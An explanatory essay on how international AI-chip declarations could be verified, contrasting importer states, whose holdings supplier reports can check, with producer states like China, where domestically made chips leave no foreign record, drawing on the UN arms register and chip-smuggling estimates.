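# Why supplier reports can check countries that import AI chips but not countries that make them

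## AI chips, the states that make them and what a treaty would ask states to declare

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running artificial intelligence models in data centers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same work. Developers train a large model by running thousands of these chips together. OpenAI reportedly used 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for GPT-4, released in 2023, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Some researchers who want international limits on AI have therefore proposed that states declare how many AI chips they hold, so that other states can check the figure. How well they could check it depends a good deal on where the declaring state gets its chips.

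### Why proposals count chips

The main reason to count chips is that the alternatives are worse. An agreement would ideally limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses computing power as a proxy. It is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on AI far beyond human ability. Anyone can copy software and training data onto a drive, but chips are expensive and specialized, frontier developers need thousands of them, and only a handful of companies can make them.

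The draft limits the arithmetic that goes into a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). States would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is slightly less than developers used for some well-known models of 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, if they ran at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues therefore require states to declare only groups of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s.

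One objection to counting chips is that algorithms improve, so a fixed number of chips can train a more capable model each year, and a chip count becomes a less reliable guide to what its owner could build. Scher and colleagues accept this, so their draft also restricts research into better training methods. Without such restrictions, negotiators would have to keep lowering the treaty's thresholds, and smaller stocks are harder to find.

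### What a declaration would contain

A declaration is a state's official statement to the other parties, or to a treaty body, of what it holds, makes, imports and exports. A full declaration for AI chips would give the number held at the start and end of a period and the numbers made, imported, exported and scrapped in between. It would also list where the chips are installed. Apart from the locations, a simple equation, the stock balance, ties the entries together:

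closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − chips scrapped

Suppose a state starts the year with 40,000 chips, makes none, imports 12,000, exports 1,000 and scraps 3,000. It should end the year with 48,000. If it declares 45,000, someone has to explain the missing 3,000. But this calculation only reveals figures that disagree with each other. If a state leaves 5,000 chips out of both its imports and its closing stock, its figures still balance. Inspectors of nuclear materials have long distinguished between whether a declaration is *correct*, meaning that what it lists is true, and whether it is *complete*, meaning that it leaves nothing out. The same terms suit chip declarations.

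Several provisions of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would supply the entries of the stock balance. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each state would submit a register of its chip clusters, giving the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days. It would announce any planned transfer of chips, at home or abroad, at least 14 days ahead and wait for the treaty body's approval. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until the treaty body had overseen their destruction and received a certificate. Without this rule, a state could plausibly claim that any missing chip had been scrapped, because AI chips typically last only a few years. A separate article covers the monitoring of production.

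The register deliberately covers only clusters, meaning chips in one place or on one fast network with a combined capacity above 16 H100s. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would qualify, but a single server would not. Scher and colleagues considered registering every loose chip but decided against it because they expect few to remain once states have listed all their clusters. That may well be right for honest states, but the register's closing stock would still be a little short of the true total, and any comparison with import figures would have to allow for the difference.

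Chips also differ in computing power, so a simple count can mislead. Analysts convert counts into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the chip market, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. By this method, a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The draft treaty defines the unit by 16-bit operations, or by a measure that weights each operation by its number of bits. The choice makes little difference for most recent chips. But a chip that matches the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and has no 8-bit mode counts as one H100-equivalent under the draft and, it seems, only about half of one under Epoch AI's rule. Negotiators would need to agree on a rule before anyone filed a declaration, or two parties honestly reporting the same shipment could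 give figures that differ by a factor of two.

No agreement in force requires a state to declare its AI chips, and the current talks between the United States and China do not cover such declarations. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. He presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, and the US trade representative said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were outside the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Days later the White House announced that both sides had agreed to the channel and to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, but it remained unclear which incidents would require an alert (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"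 dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries will also use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision that uses AI. The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two presidents expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

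### From design to data center

An H100 passes through several companies and countries before anyone can train a model on it. Nvidia designs the chip in California. Its engineers specify what the chip should do, model its circuits, and use specialized software to turn the model into a physical layout. IAPS reports that this takes a year or more for a leading chip. The engineers design for one manufacturing process, using technical data from the factory that will run it, so Nvidia cannot simply take the finished files to another manufacturer.

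That factory (a "fab") belongs to TSMC of Taiwan. It makes chips on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon, typically 30 centimeters across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it, and etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat this layer by layer, over hundreds of steps. For the finest patterns, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. They add that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

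The processor also needs memory close by. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips with wiring running vertically through it. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea make most of it, and Micron of the United States makes most of the rest. A step called advanced packaging joins the stacks to the processor. TSMC cuts the finished wafer into individual dies, and tests show which of them work. TSMC then uses a technique it calls CoWoS to mount a working processor die next to six memory stacks on a shared base that carries signals between them. (The common versions of the H100 ship with only five of the six stacks switched on.) The packaged chip then goes through final tests at extreme temperatures and voltages.

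Finished chips from the packaging plant must be built into servers before they can be used. Contract manufacturers, the largest of which is Taiwan's Foxconn, put the chips on circuit boards, usually eight to a server for the H100, and add ordinary processors, networking and cooling. The servers then go to a data center, usually one that belongs to or serves a large American company such as Microsoft. A chip has no fixed address for a treaty register to record until it reaches the data center.

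Other AI chips take much the same route but start with a different designer. AMD, also American, sends its designs to TSMC, and so does Google for its TPUs. Huawei is the main exception. It designs its Ascend chips in China and now relies mostly on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, to make them.

A treaty would have to define the point at which a state has "made" an AI chip. A processor die is of little use for training large models without memory, and a memory stack can't compute on its own. But if production counted only from packaging onward, a state could stockpile unpackaged dies and memory without declaring any chips. The production article in the draft by Scher and colleagues would therefore have monitoring begin with the wafers and the memory.

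### Who owns the world's AI chips

Ownership is about as concentrated as production. At the end of 2025 five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The industry calls these companies hyperscalers. In a later breakdown Epoch AI put their share at 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock of some 20 million H100-equivalents. Nearly 4 million of Google's came from its own TPUs, which the common figure of 80 to 95 percent for Nvidia's share of the AI chip market leaves out.

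Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, perhaps a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found that their combined share had fallen over time and was smaller than that of any leading American hyperscaler. The rest belonged to smaller cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and a large group of other buyers that the estimates do not break down.

These shares count chips by the company that owns them, but a treaty declaration would count them by territory, so a treaty body could not use the shares as national totals. American hyperscalers often build data centers abroad, and an American-owned cluster in Malaysia would appear in Malaysia's declaration. The shares also don't show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, and Chinese companies rent some of theirs in other countries. The 5 percent for China excludes both the capacity that Chinese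 companies rent abroad and chips smuggled in past US export controls. Epoch AI thinks the smuggled volumes may be significant, but too small to close much of the gap with the American companies.

The estimates are also imprecise about timing. They rest mainly on the sales that chip companies report, and those companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, who may be a server assembler. According to Epoch AI, weeks or months can then pass before the chips are running in a data center, and chips the seller still has in stock are not counted. States that compiled declarations from company records would have the same problem, because on any reporting date a fair number of chips would be in a warehouse or on an aircraft.

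### Importer states and producer states

An importer state makes no AI chips and gets all it has from abroad. A producer state has factories on its territory where companies make AI chips or essential parts of them. The factory's location decides the category, so a state that only designs chips, or owns a company that manufactures them elsewhere, is not a producer. The Netherlands is a borderline case because ASML's machines are not chips or parts of chips, but every leading fab needs them.

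The great majority of states, including Norway and the United Arab Emirates, import AI chips but don't make them. The states that matter most to an AI treaty tend to be part maker and part importer. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and buys finished Nvidia chips for its own data centers. The United States imports most of its AI chips, although TSMC now produces wafers for Nvidia at a plant in Arizona. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, using Dutch machines and largely Korean memory.

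Taiwan poses another problem because most governments do not recognize it as a state, so it could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for chip factories modeled on one from nuclear arms control. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It is unclear whether Beijing would accept a similar arrangement for such a valuable industry.

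China both imports AI chips and makes them, and it is shifting toward making its own. For years its companies bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, each from a foreign seller. Epoch AI reports that by early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of new AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, after tighter US controls interrupted Nvidia's official exports. Washington has since allowed Chinese companies to buy the H200, a more advanced Nvidia chip, under license. Bessent said in November that few orders had come in, which he attributed to China's effort to develop its own chips, AsiaOne reported.

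## How a supplier's report checks an importer's declaration

Every AI chip in an importer state came from abroad, so a seller in another country should have a record of it. A treaty can use those records by requiring mirror reporting, in which the exporting and importing governments both report each transfer. If an importer understates its purchases, the two sets of reports won't match unless its suppliers understate their sales by the same amount.

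Governments have tried this with weapons for over thirty years. In 1991, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the UN General Assembly set up a Register of Conventional Arms. It asked states to voluntarily report their exports and imports of seven kinds of major weapon each year, including tanks, combat aircraft and warships. Weapons that a state made for itself were a separate and disputed matter. In *Arms Watch*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf (1993) assessed the register's first year of reports. They wrote that the register "has no monitoring or verification mechanism", and UN staff only filed the reports and passed them on. The only check inside the register was the comparison of exporters' entries with importers' entries, which they thought could serve much of the purpose of formal verification.

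### Matching two reports of one transfer

The analyst takes both sides' entries for the same period, pairs them by exporter, importer and type of goods, and compares the quantities. For 1992, Laurance and colleagues began with the 159 transfers that exporters had reported, then added 33 that appeared only on importers' forms. Bolivia, for example, reported 36 artillery pieces from China that China had left out. Of the 192 transfers, the two sides agreed on 51. In 17 cases both reported the transfer but gave different numbers. In 73 cases one government had filed a report but omitted that transfer, and in the remaining 51 one government had filed nothing.

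The results did not improve as countries gained experience with reporting. Wezeman (2019), in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, found 81 export entries for which the importer had also filed a report. Only 20 matched an import entry, even though he accepted differences of up to 25 percent.

The 1993 study accepted differences of up to 15 percent, so it counted a match when France reported sending Singapore 26 artillery pieces and Singapore reported receiving 24. That margin is too wide for chips, because a delivery of 60,000 could be missing 9,000 and still count as a match. Those 9,000 would be enough for more than 500 clusters at the 16-H100 threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A chip treaty could be much stricter if suppliers listed serial numbers, because the two governments could then compare individual chips.

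A gap between two reports is a reason to ask questions, but the explanation is often mundane. The United States reported sending 492 tanks to Greece in 1992, while Greece reported receiving 347 from the United States. Germany reported delivering a submarine to South Korea that year because the two sides had signed the papers. South Korea did not list the submarine, which was still on sea trials under the German flag in early 1993. Laurance and colleagues found no evidence that any government had cheated. They attributed the discrepancies to honest mistakes and to governments' freedom to interpret the rules.

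The arms register had no procedure for seeking an explanation, so governments had to raise their questions through ordinary diplomacy. A chip treaty could allow in-person inspections. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes several ways to follow up a shipment and suggests that future AI agreements could use them too. Inspectors can visit the site, which is effective but slow and expensive. An auditor can direct a video walkthrough, which is cheaper but easier to fake. Software can also estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to respond to trusted servers, though this reveals little while the chip is in transit or in a warehouse. The US agency that enforces chip export controls already struggles to carry out its checks with a small budget and outdated technology, so a treaty body would probably have to save site visits for the larger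 discrepancies.

### From shipments to stocks

Matching shipments checks only the imports in a declaration. To check how many chips a state holds, the treaty body needs the whole stock balance. An importer makes no chips, so its closing stock is its opening stock plus imports, minus exports and scrapped chips. Supplier governments report the state's imports, and the government of any country that buys chips from it reports its exports. If inspectors have also witnessed the scrapping and everyone accepts the opening stock, the treaty body can calculate what the state should hold before opening its declaration.

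Suppose State A starts the year with 100,000 chips. It declares that it imported 40,000, exported none and scrapped 5,000, so it reports a closing stock of 135,000. But its suppliers report shipping it 60,000.

| | State A's declaration | Calculation from supplier reports |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Imports | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Scrapped | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Closing stock | 135,000 | 155,000 |

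State A's figures balance, and only the suppliers' reports show that 20,000 chips need explaining. State A might reply that 6,000 of them were still on their way at the end of December and that it had resold another 4,000 to State B but forgotten to declare the sale. Both claims are easy to test. The 6,000 should appear among State A's imports for the following year, and State B should have declared 4,000 chips from State A. If both claims are true, 10,000 chips are still missing. The suppliers' invoices should name the companies that bought them, so inspectors would know where to start.

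The opening stock is harder to establish. If State A had hidden 15,000 more chips before the treaty began, both columns would be 15,000 too low and the gap would still be 20,000. But an importer's opening stock is made up entirely of earlier imports, and because the chips are short-lived, suppliers' past sales records could account for most of it. A data explorer described in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* already does something similar with public data, combining customs records with estimates of domestic production to show where AI chips have gone since 2022. By its estimates, 72 percent of the computing power ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

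Supplier reports are useful even when the importer reports nothing. Saudi Arabia filed no report for 1992, so Laurance and colleagues wrote one for it from the reports of its five suppliers. Their report listed 483 armored vehicles, 175 artillery pieces, 11 combat aircraft and some 50,000 rockets and missiles. For 2017, Australia listed the number of missiles and launchers it had imported from the United States as "Not declared", but the US report listed four. Trade statistics can give a rougher picture of chip imports. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to almost $1.9 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. These figures give the value of all computers exported, and some of the machines may not have stayed in Malaysia.

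### What has to be true for the comparison to work

The gap of 20,000 chips is only good evidence if the supplier answers to a different government from the importer, if every supplier reports, if both sides count the same things, and if they have no shared reason to lie. The recent trade in chips for China suggests that counting the same things can be difficult. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes records of Nvidia and AMD chips that US officials approved between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped". Meanwhile, *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) reports that some 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China, and that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a personal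 newsletter citing Reuters. If they are roughly right, an exporter that counted licenses would report more than 879,000 chips, one that counted departures might report 600,000 or more, and an importer that counted arrivals on the mainland might report only tens of thousands, without either side lying. A treaty would need to choose one event to count, preferably delivery, and settle whose stock includes chips stored in Hong Kong.

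Ownership causes a similar problem. Wezeman notes that the United States leaves leased and loaned weapons out of its arms reports because it still owns them, while recipients often report them as imports. An American cloud company that moves its own chips to its data center in Malaysia has not sold them either. The exporter would have to report all chips that cross the border, whoever owns them.

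Ordinary customs data would not be enough, partly because so many chips travel inside other products. According to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work*, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips of all kinds, but the chips it makes and those it reports importing add up to only half of what it uses. Much of the rest presumably arrives inside phones, servers and other finished goods. Since AI chips usually reach a data center inside servers, the supplier and the importer would both have to report the number of chips in each server.

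A treaty body should compare the figures for each reporting period as well as the running total, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out over several years. Over 2018 to 2024, US and Chinese figures for their trade with each other differed by only 1.3 percent in total. But CFR's *China's Customs-BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* says that trade through Hong Kong had traditionally pushed US import figures above China's export figures, and warns that the total hides a break in that pattern.

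A missing supplier report weakens the check more than a missing importer report. Nine of the ten largest arms exporters reported to the arms register for 2017, against three of the ten largest importers. But when a supplier stays outside the system, there may be no record to compare with the importer's declaration. Laurance and colleagues could not have reconstructed a country's imports from North Korea, because North Korea had not reported its exports. Similarly, if China stayed out of a chip treaty and Huawei sold 10,000 Ascend chips to State A, State A could omit them and its declaration would still agree with every supplier report. A legal duty to report would help, though perhaps less than hoped. For 2017, 61 percent of the states that had to report under the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 did so, compared with 25 percent of UN members for the voluntary register. A chip treaty has the advantage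 that only a handful of governments oversee most of the supply.

It isn't always clear which government a supplier answers to. The US subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker has freely exported Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to an investigation that Asia Times described in September 2026. Such a subsidiary would report to the US government, but its Chinese parent might want it to understate shipments to China. The treaty body could guard against this by collecting reports from the chip's designer and contract manufacturer as well as the final seller, since all three handle the same chips.

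If both governments want to hide a transfer, comparing their reports won't reveal it. In 2017 Russia publicly announced the delivery of at least four tanks to Belarus, but neither country reported them to the register. Wezeman suggests that such omissions could be mistakes or could be agreed between the two sides. Laurance and colleagues had already warned that governments might coordinate their figures before filing them. Russia's announcement made the missing tanks noticeable, but a secret shipment of chips to an ally would be much harder to notice.

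### Chips that pass through third countries

Smuggling can defeat the check even when every supplier is honest. Suppose suppliers ship 10,000 chips to State C, and a dealer there secretly sends them on to State A. The suppliers correctly report 10,000 chips for State C and none for State A, so State A can leave the chips out of its declaration and still pass the check. State C now holds 10,000 fewer chips than the supplier reports imply. But if State C copied its closing stock from import records without counting the chips, its declaration will also match those reports. Somebody has to count the chips in State C to catch the smuggling, and the treaty's members may not have been worried about that country.

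Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia, has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Comparing the two figures leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Nobody has proved publicly that they went to China, and Epoch AI's calculations allow for the possibility that none did.

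Smugglers also change the labels. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers that contained AI chips but were declared as "computer components" and bound for elsewhere in Asia (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers labeled as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). The country has required permits for shipments of US-origin AI chips since 2025, and it now says it is working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). If the three governments compared their records, they might notice chips that enter Malaysia and never reach a data center. But a mislabeled shipment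 would not appear among the AI chips in the exporter's records.

A shipment missing from the exporter's records may still appear in the importer's. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers the gap consistent with smuggling on that scale. The trade figures alone can't prove it, because they record the value of the servers but not which chips are inside. China's records were fuller, probably because its importers had less to hide. The United States restricts exports of these chips to China, but selling them inside China is legal. A treaty that limited China's stock of chips would give Chinese importers a reason to mislabel the servers too, and the gap might then disappear even if smuggling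 didn't fall.

Detailed trade records can sometimes identify individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used such records to trace 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, well under one percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

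### Estimates of smuggling into China

Analysts have to estimate the total number of smuggled chips from the cases that come to light. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a paper on chip smuggling by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. According to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), they estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000. As part of their evidence, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. They described these data as patchy and likely unreliable (CNAS 2025). A dealer might list chips he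 only hopes to obtain, or two dealers might offer the same ones.

Epoch AI published a more recent estimate in April 2026, covering smuggling through the end of 2025. It estimated the total from both ends of the trade, and one calculation started with the diversions of chips from legitimate supply chains alleged in indictments and press investigations. In the largest case, US prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through another company. All the cases together came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which brought the estimate to about 530,000.

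The other calculation began with sales inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling and arrived at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining the two calculations, with more weight on the first, gave 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips, because many of those smuggled in 2025 were newer models more powerful than an H100. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a similar estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025.

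Estimates from the two ends of the trade agree fairly well, but both rest on guesses. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. This uncertainty explains much of the width of the estimated range. Epoch AI's estimate is also not entirely independent of the earlier work it agrees with, because its figures for Chinese dealers came largely from the CNAS paper. An estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure.

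Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power, and the top of its range is more than half. A treaty body that relied on suppliers' reports of shipments to China would have missed nearly all of these chips, because the suppliers had recorded them as sold elsewhere.

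## Why the check fails when chips are made and kept in one country

A smuggled chip at least leaves a record with the company that first sold it, even if the record names the wrong country. A chip that a state makes for its own use may leave no record abroad at all, and nobody has to forge a label or bribe a dealer to bring that about. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A report can test a declaration only if its author is free to contradict the state that made the declaration.
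2. Companies report under the law of the state they operate in, so that state can decide what they report.
3. Chips that a state makes and installs on its own territory never cross a border, so no foreign seller, buyer or customs office records them.
4. The only reports on those chips therefore come from companies under the declaring state's control, and such reports cannot test its declaration.

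Each premise has exceptions. A company that obeys its government can still make mistakes, and inspectors can ask about any published figures that contradict the declaration. Old records, such as a sales report from 2024, are fairly believable whoever wrote them, because no treaty then gave anyone a reason to falsify them. Multinational companies also answer to more than one government. TSMC's plant in Arizona operates under US law, but managers at the company's headquarters in Taiwan presumably know how many wafers the plant makes, and the US government could not easily stop Taiwan's government from asking them.

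A foreign designer should have a record of a chip even if the chip is made and kept in one country. If TSMC makes an Nvidia chip in Taiwan and a Taiwanese company installs it there, the finished chip may never leave the island, but Nvidia should have a record of it in California. The argument that nobody abroad has a record therefore applies in full only where the designer, the factory and the buyer all answer to the same government. Huawei's Ascend chips are the closest example. SMIC makes most of them in China, and Epoch AI assigns all of them to Chinese customers because it has no evidence of significant sales abroad. Other countries may have records of the foreign parts and machines used to make such chips, but a record of a machine does not show how many chips it made.

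### One equation with two unknowns

Now suppose State B makes its own AI chips and imports none. It starts the year with 1,000,000 chips and declares that it made 500,000, exported 300,000 and scrapped 50,000, which leaves a closing stock of 1,150,000. In fact, its factories made 600,000 chips, and State B kept the extra 100,000.

| | State B's declaration | True figures |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
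| Production | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Exports | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Scrapped | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Closing stock | 1,150,000 | 1,250,000 |

The treaty body asks the importing states what they received from State B, and their reports add up to 300,000 chips. Inspectors watched workers destroy the 50,000 scrapped chips. Every figure an outsider can check is right, and the declaration balances. None of these checks reveals the other 100,000 chips, four times as many as OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4.

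Better export reports would not help. If everyone accepts the figures for opening stock, exports and scrapping, the stock balance becomes:

closing stock = 650,000 + production

This is one equation with two unknowns, production and closing stock. Production of 500,000 and a closing stock of 1,150,000 satisfy it, but so do 600,000 and 1,250,000, or 900,000 and 1,550,000. Supplier reports were enough for an importer like State A because its production is zero, which leaves only the closing stock unknown. For State B, foreign reports give a minimum for total production over the years, which is the number of chips it exported, but a treaty that limits chips needs a maximum.

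Serial numbers add little here. State B could list genuine serial numbers for 500,000 chips and omit the other 100,000, which its factories could number in a separate series or leave unnumbered. The list would be incomplete, but every number on it would be correct, and every chip that turned up abroad would be on it.

State B's opening stock also deserves less trust than an importer's, because foreign suppliers have no record of it. It consists of chips that State B made earlier and did not export, so the same problem affects every previous year. If State B hides 100,000 chips a year for four years, it will have 400,000 hidden chips, less any that have broken down, but each year's declared opening stock will still equal the previous year's declared closing stock.

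To solve the equation, someone has to measure production or closing stock without relying on State B. If inspectors establish that the factories made 600,000 chips, the closing stock must be 1,250,000, and State B has to explain why it declared fewer. Counting the chips in State B's data centers could lead to the same result if the inspectors know about all the data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests locating the chips at some starting point and then keeping them under observation. Inspectors could locate the chips by confirming a state's own report on site or by monitoring its factories.

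The measurement does not have to be exact. State B's hidden chips are 17 percent of its true production for the year but only 8 percent of its true closing stock, so an estimate of production with a 10 percent error could reveal them, while a count of the stock with the same error might not. After four years at the same rates, the hidden chips would be a fifth of the true stock, and a rough count would be more likely to reveal them.

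### Checking companies and checking their government

State B's own government can check its chipmaker much more easily than foreign inspectors can. Suppose the government is honest and suspects its only chipmaker, which reports making 500,000 chips and selling 200,000 of them at home. Officials ask the domestic buyers for their purchase records, which add up to 300,000 chips. The chipmaker has left out 100,000 chips, and the officials know which customers to visit. They can also compare bank payments and tax returns, and prosecute anyone who lies.

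This is mirror reporting inside one country. It works because the chipmaker and the buyers keep separate records, and the officials take orders from neither. The chipmaker might persuade a buyer to falsify its records too, but it would have to persuade every customer that received undeclared chips.

If the government wants the 100,000 chips for itself, it can tell the chipmaker to report 200,000 domestic sales and the buyers to report 200,000 purchases. The two sets of records will match, but another state that receives both learns nothing from the match, because the government dictated both figures. Records from ten more companies would not help if the government could dictate those too.

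Scher and Thiergart concentrate on this harder problem. They assume that well-resourced states will try to defeat the checks, and they suggest reading their report as an answer to how the US and Chinese governments could verify each other's compliance with an agreement. They note that many of the same methods would also suit domestic regulation, where the adversaries are less capable. But methods that work for domestic regulation may not work between states. Comparing sales records, for example, would catch a dishonest company but may be useless against a state that can rewrite the records.

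Some cases would fall between the two. A defense ministry might buy chips in secret, so the officials who file the treaty declaration unknowingly leave them out. Or a government might avoid closely investigating a company whose extra chips are useful to it. Other states could not easily tell either case from one where the government and its companies are honest. A treaty should probably still require domestic checks, because they would catch companies that cheat without their government's knowledge.

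### What listed companies tell their investors

Many of the companies involved, including Nvidia, TSMC and the five hyperscalers, are publicly traded and owe their investors accurate accounts. They publish accounts regularly, outside auditors examine the annual ones, and investors can sue over false statements. If State B were the United States, its companies might therefore seem to be independent sources, since the government would have trouble getting all of them to deceive their shareholders.

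One difficulty is that the accounts measure sales in money. For the three months to April 26, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $81.6 billion, of which $75.2 billion came from data center products. It split the data center figure almost evenly between hyperscalers and all other customers but did not give the number of chips. Three direct customers, which Nvidia did not name, accounted for 54 percent of total revenue.

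The accounts are also a poor guide to where the chips are. Nvidia used to break down its revenue by shipping destination, but in the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Nvidia said this gives a better picture of where its revenue comes from, which may be true for investors, but a treaty would count chips by the territory they are in.

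By the new method, customers headquartered in the United States accounted for $63.8 billion of the revenue for the April quarter, those in Taiwan for $12.0 billion, and those in China, including Hong Kong, for $4.6 billion. The Taiwanese figure is a poor guide to the number of chips in Taiwan. Nvidia estimated in its *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026 that 76 percent of its data center revenue from Taiwanese customers came from chips and equipment for end customers in the United States and Europe.

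TSMC's accounts are even harder to convert into a count of AI chips, because the company sells manufacturing services to chip designers. It reports revenue by manufacturing process and by broad market, and its high-performance computing category includes ordinary server processors as well as AI chips.

The hyperscalers report their capital spending, but Epoch AI found that they do not say how much of it goes to AI chips. Amazon's total, for example, includes warehouses for its retail business. Figures for actual purchases are rare. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, by the end of the year, but it never confirmed whether it did.

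Analysts can estimate the missing figures, but with margins of error wide enough to hide State B's 100,000 chips. Epoch AI puts Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 at 21 percent. A rougher calculation from Microsoft's capital spending gave about 18 percent, which Epoch AI considers consistent with the first. On revenue of roughly $200 billion, the three-point difference is $6 billion, or 150,000 chips at $40,000 each.

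Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (probably counted in H100-equivalents) to specific companies. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner, even though no treaty has yet given those owners a reason to hide.

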